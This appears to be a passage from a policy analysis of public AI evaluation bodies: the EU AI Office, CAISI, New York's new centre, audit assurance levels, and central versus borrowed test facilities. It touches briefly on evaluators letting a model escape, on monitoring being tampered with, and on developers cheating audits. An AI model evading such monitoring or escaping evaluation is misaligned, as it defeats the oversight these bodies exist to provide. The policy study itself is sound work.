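The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the amended text on the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can evaluate these models on two grounds. It can check whether a developer complies with the AI Act when the documents the developer has supplied are not enough, and it can investigate systemic risks, meaning serious risks from the most advanced models, especially after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, and any request for access must state its purpose and set a deadline.

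The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows "access" to include a model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, so a developer cannot comply by offering an API too slow for serious testing. It can also make the developer stop logging the tests, which Britain's AI Security Institute could only ask for. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

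A developer that refuses access for an evaluation or breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage.

It is less clear whether the office can examine an unreleased model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can. The office's power to keep a model off the market supports this reading, since that power would be of little use if the office had to wait for the launch. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The office can therefore probably examine a model about to launch in Europe, but may not be able to examine an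 internal prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Even when the office can examine a model, the Act does not require an official test before every release.

The AI Office's size is a more immediate limit. Its enforcement team has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. With teams of that size working for that long, the AI Office could run six evaluations at once and 18 a year, but only if the 36 staff did nothing else. They also have to question developers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra ones for developers whose models pose systemic risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, also notes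 that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can draw them from a standing list or from the scientific panel, so the developer does not pick its own evaluator. The developer may object to an expert whose independence it doubts, but the Commission decides.

Such experts may be hard to find. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares staff or resources with an AI company or has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. METR uses free computing from developers, and Apollo Research and Transluce have agreements with OpenAI. These ties would not automatically disqualify them, but the organisations that know frontier models best will often have the most ties to declare. The Commission could accept an expert with ties to one developer for evaluations of another,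 if it publishes those ties.

### Washington's voluntary agreements

The American counterpart, CAISI, has no comparable power. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. It chooses its own tests, and the developers can learn from them.

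The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It separately calls for the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to invest in testbeds for fields including farming, transport and healthcare, where researchers can try AI systems in realistic conditions and help bring them to market. These testbeds have a similar aim to the TEFs.

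Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter testing program in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, and would bar developers from deploying one without taking part. The department could ask for the weights and the training data, and a developer that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department is a sensible choice in one respect, since its national laboratories already employ nuclear scientists, biologists and security specialists.

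Licensing private evaluators, another idea before Congress, would let the government set minimum standards of skill and security, and revoke the licence of an evaluator that let a model escape or wrote a false report. But a licence would not oblige developers to give the evaluator access, and a developer that could choose among licence holders could still choose the most lenient one. Gujarat also licensed its auditors, and under the old system they still reported most factories that broke pollution limits as compliant. A licensing law would also need to give evaluators access and specify who assigns them.

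### New York's centre

On 10 November 2026 New York launched its Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that more than 80 scientists will take part while staying at their own institutions. The interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. The centre will test the safety and security of the most advanced models, develop testing tools and standards, and research subjects such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026) adds that it will train AI safety experts. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026)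 lists manipulation, dangerous results and loss of privacy among the problems it will examine.

The centre has $30 million from private donors, an initial $25 million from SUNY, and further state support. It can also use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project that the state runs with private partners. SUNY says Tom Secunda, the Bloomberg co-founder who led the donation, also chairs Empire AI's board. There is no sign of a problem, but the centre would be more secure if its funding and computing did not both depend partly on him.

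New York apparently has no right to obtain unreleased models. The state's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027. They will also have to publish information about their models and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but none of these duties involves giving the centre a model. Governor Kathy Hochul said at the launch that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." But unless a developer agrees to a test, the centre will have to rely mostly on the developer's own account of a model that is not yet on sale.

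The centre can still test released models through their APIs and run models with published weights on its own computers. It could repeat the American and British tests of Kimi K3, for example. To test models before release, it would need an agreement like CAISI's or a change in the law. When the state buys AI, it could also write access for the centre into the contract.

| | New EU testbed | Union testing pilot | AI Office | CAISI | New York centre |
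|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Help companies test products | Prepare tests for national inspectors | Enforce the rules for general-purpose models | Test for national security risks | Research and independent testing |
| Access | The client's product | AI systems on the market | Whatever the evaluation needs, including weights | By agreement, including before release | Public access, or by agreement |
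| Budget | €16 million from the EU, plus national money | €1.5 million | Part of the Commission's budget | Up to $10 million in 2024 | $55 million, plus state support |
| Staff | Consortium not yet chosen | Project team | Unit of 36 | Federal staff at NIST | More than 80 affiliated scientists |
| Who sets the tests? | Probably the client | The team, based on the AI Act | The office or its experts | CAISI | The centre |
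| Do results bind anyone? | No | No, but inspectors could act on them later | They can lead to fines or a sales ban | No | No |

### What could a public facility certify?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an outside audit of a developer can justify. An AAL is not a safety rating, since an audit at a high AAL might establish beyond doubt that a company is careless. Unlike the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues matched to the EU's Code of Practice, AALs cover the whole company as well as the model.

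| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, with API access to several versions and some internal documents | These methods found no sign that the model can help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with next-word probabilities, internal records and staff interviews | The company's test results are correct, and it followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
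| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the chips | The company is respecting a computing limit, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

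Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business if the recommendations were adopted. But they acknowledge that an AAL-1 audit can prove little, since the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust and the conclusion soon goes out of date.

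A public facility could reach AAL-1 now if the developer cooperates. AAL-1 requires access to several versions of the model and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. CAISI's agreements can provide this kind of access, but New York's centre could not get it through an ordinary customer account. Any certificate should name the model version, the methods and an expiry date, and it should lapse earlier if the developer changes the model. An AAL-1 certificate should not describe the model as "certified safe".

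At AAL-2, much of the evidence is inside the company. To find out whether a developer followed its own release rules, auditors have to read its decision records, interview staff and rerun some of its tests. A legal right to enter the company and see its records would help them much more than a better laboratory would. Of the five bodies in the first table, only the AI Office has the power to require most of this from an unwilling developer. With enough staff, it could certify that a company did what it said it did for one release.

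The AI Office would find AAL-3 harder, even though it can demand the weights, because it must state a purpose for each request, while AAL-3 auditors stay for years and may examine anything that worries them. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. No public facility could honestly certify either level today. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to checking an arms-control treaty. Governments may be essential at that level because it requires intelligence about hidden computing sites and the authority to inspect them.

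The paper estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels, but it describes these figures as very uncertain. New York's $55 million would pay for roughly 90 to 180 audits at AAL-1 if the centre spent it on nothing else. Continuous audits of four developers, at $5 million a year each, would use up the money in less than three years.

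### One facility or many borrowed laboratories?

A government that wants to test models for several dangers could do all the testing in one place, or it could keep a small core team and borrow a hospital, a biology laboratory or an industrial test site when a particular risk requires one.

Cyber tests suit a single facility because every new frontier model needs them, and the same staff and sealed network can test one model after another. Staff who use the network every month are also more likely to notice a connection left open. The facility can give all models the same tasks and budget, which makes the scores easier to compare, and fewer people need to know the secret tasks.

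This works less well for biology. If the facility ran two eight-week laboratory trials a year, a dedicated laboratory would stand empty for the other 36 weeks. Building a hospital ward and a small power plant for occasional tests would be just as wasteful. Specialists in these fields also tend to stay where they can practise, so a central facility might have good equipment but no staff who know how a control room runs on a night shift.

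Each borrowed laboratory adds another chance for a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular that left a test network connected to the internet, and more people who could leak a model that lacks safeguards. Brundage and colleagues address part of this risk by having one lead auditor coordinate the subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

Independence is another difficulty, particularly in Europe. The TEFs already have the farms, hospitals and factories that a core team at the AI Office would want to use. But a busy TEF site may have signed contracts with dozens of AI companies in the past year, and the Commission would have to consider those contracts before appointing the site as an expert. A hospital that tests a start-up's scanning software is probably independent enough to help examine an OpenAI model, unless the software is built on that model.

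Speed is the best argument for the single facility, because a new laboratory trial can take longer to organise than a developer will wait. A core team can reduce this delay by making arrangements before it needs them. It could pay a biology laboratory to reserve eight weeks twice a year, with safety rules, ethical approval and a list of volunteers already in place. It would also decide in advance which score on a written test triggers a trial. When a model passes that score, the team would bring it on the team's own locked computers, so that the laboratory never holds the password.

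Secure enclaves may later make this easier. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried them with OpenMined software that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

Most governments would do better with a core team that owns its cyber ranges and secure computers and borrows other facilities. The team would reserve laboratory time so that it is ready to test, and in some years that time would go unused. An official who cancels the reservation to save money should have to explain how the country would test the next model that passes the trigger score.
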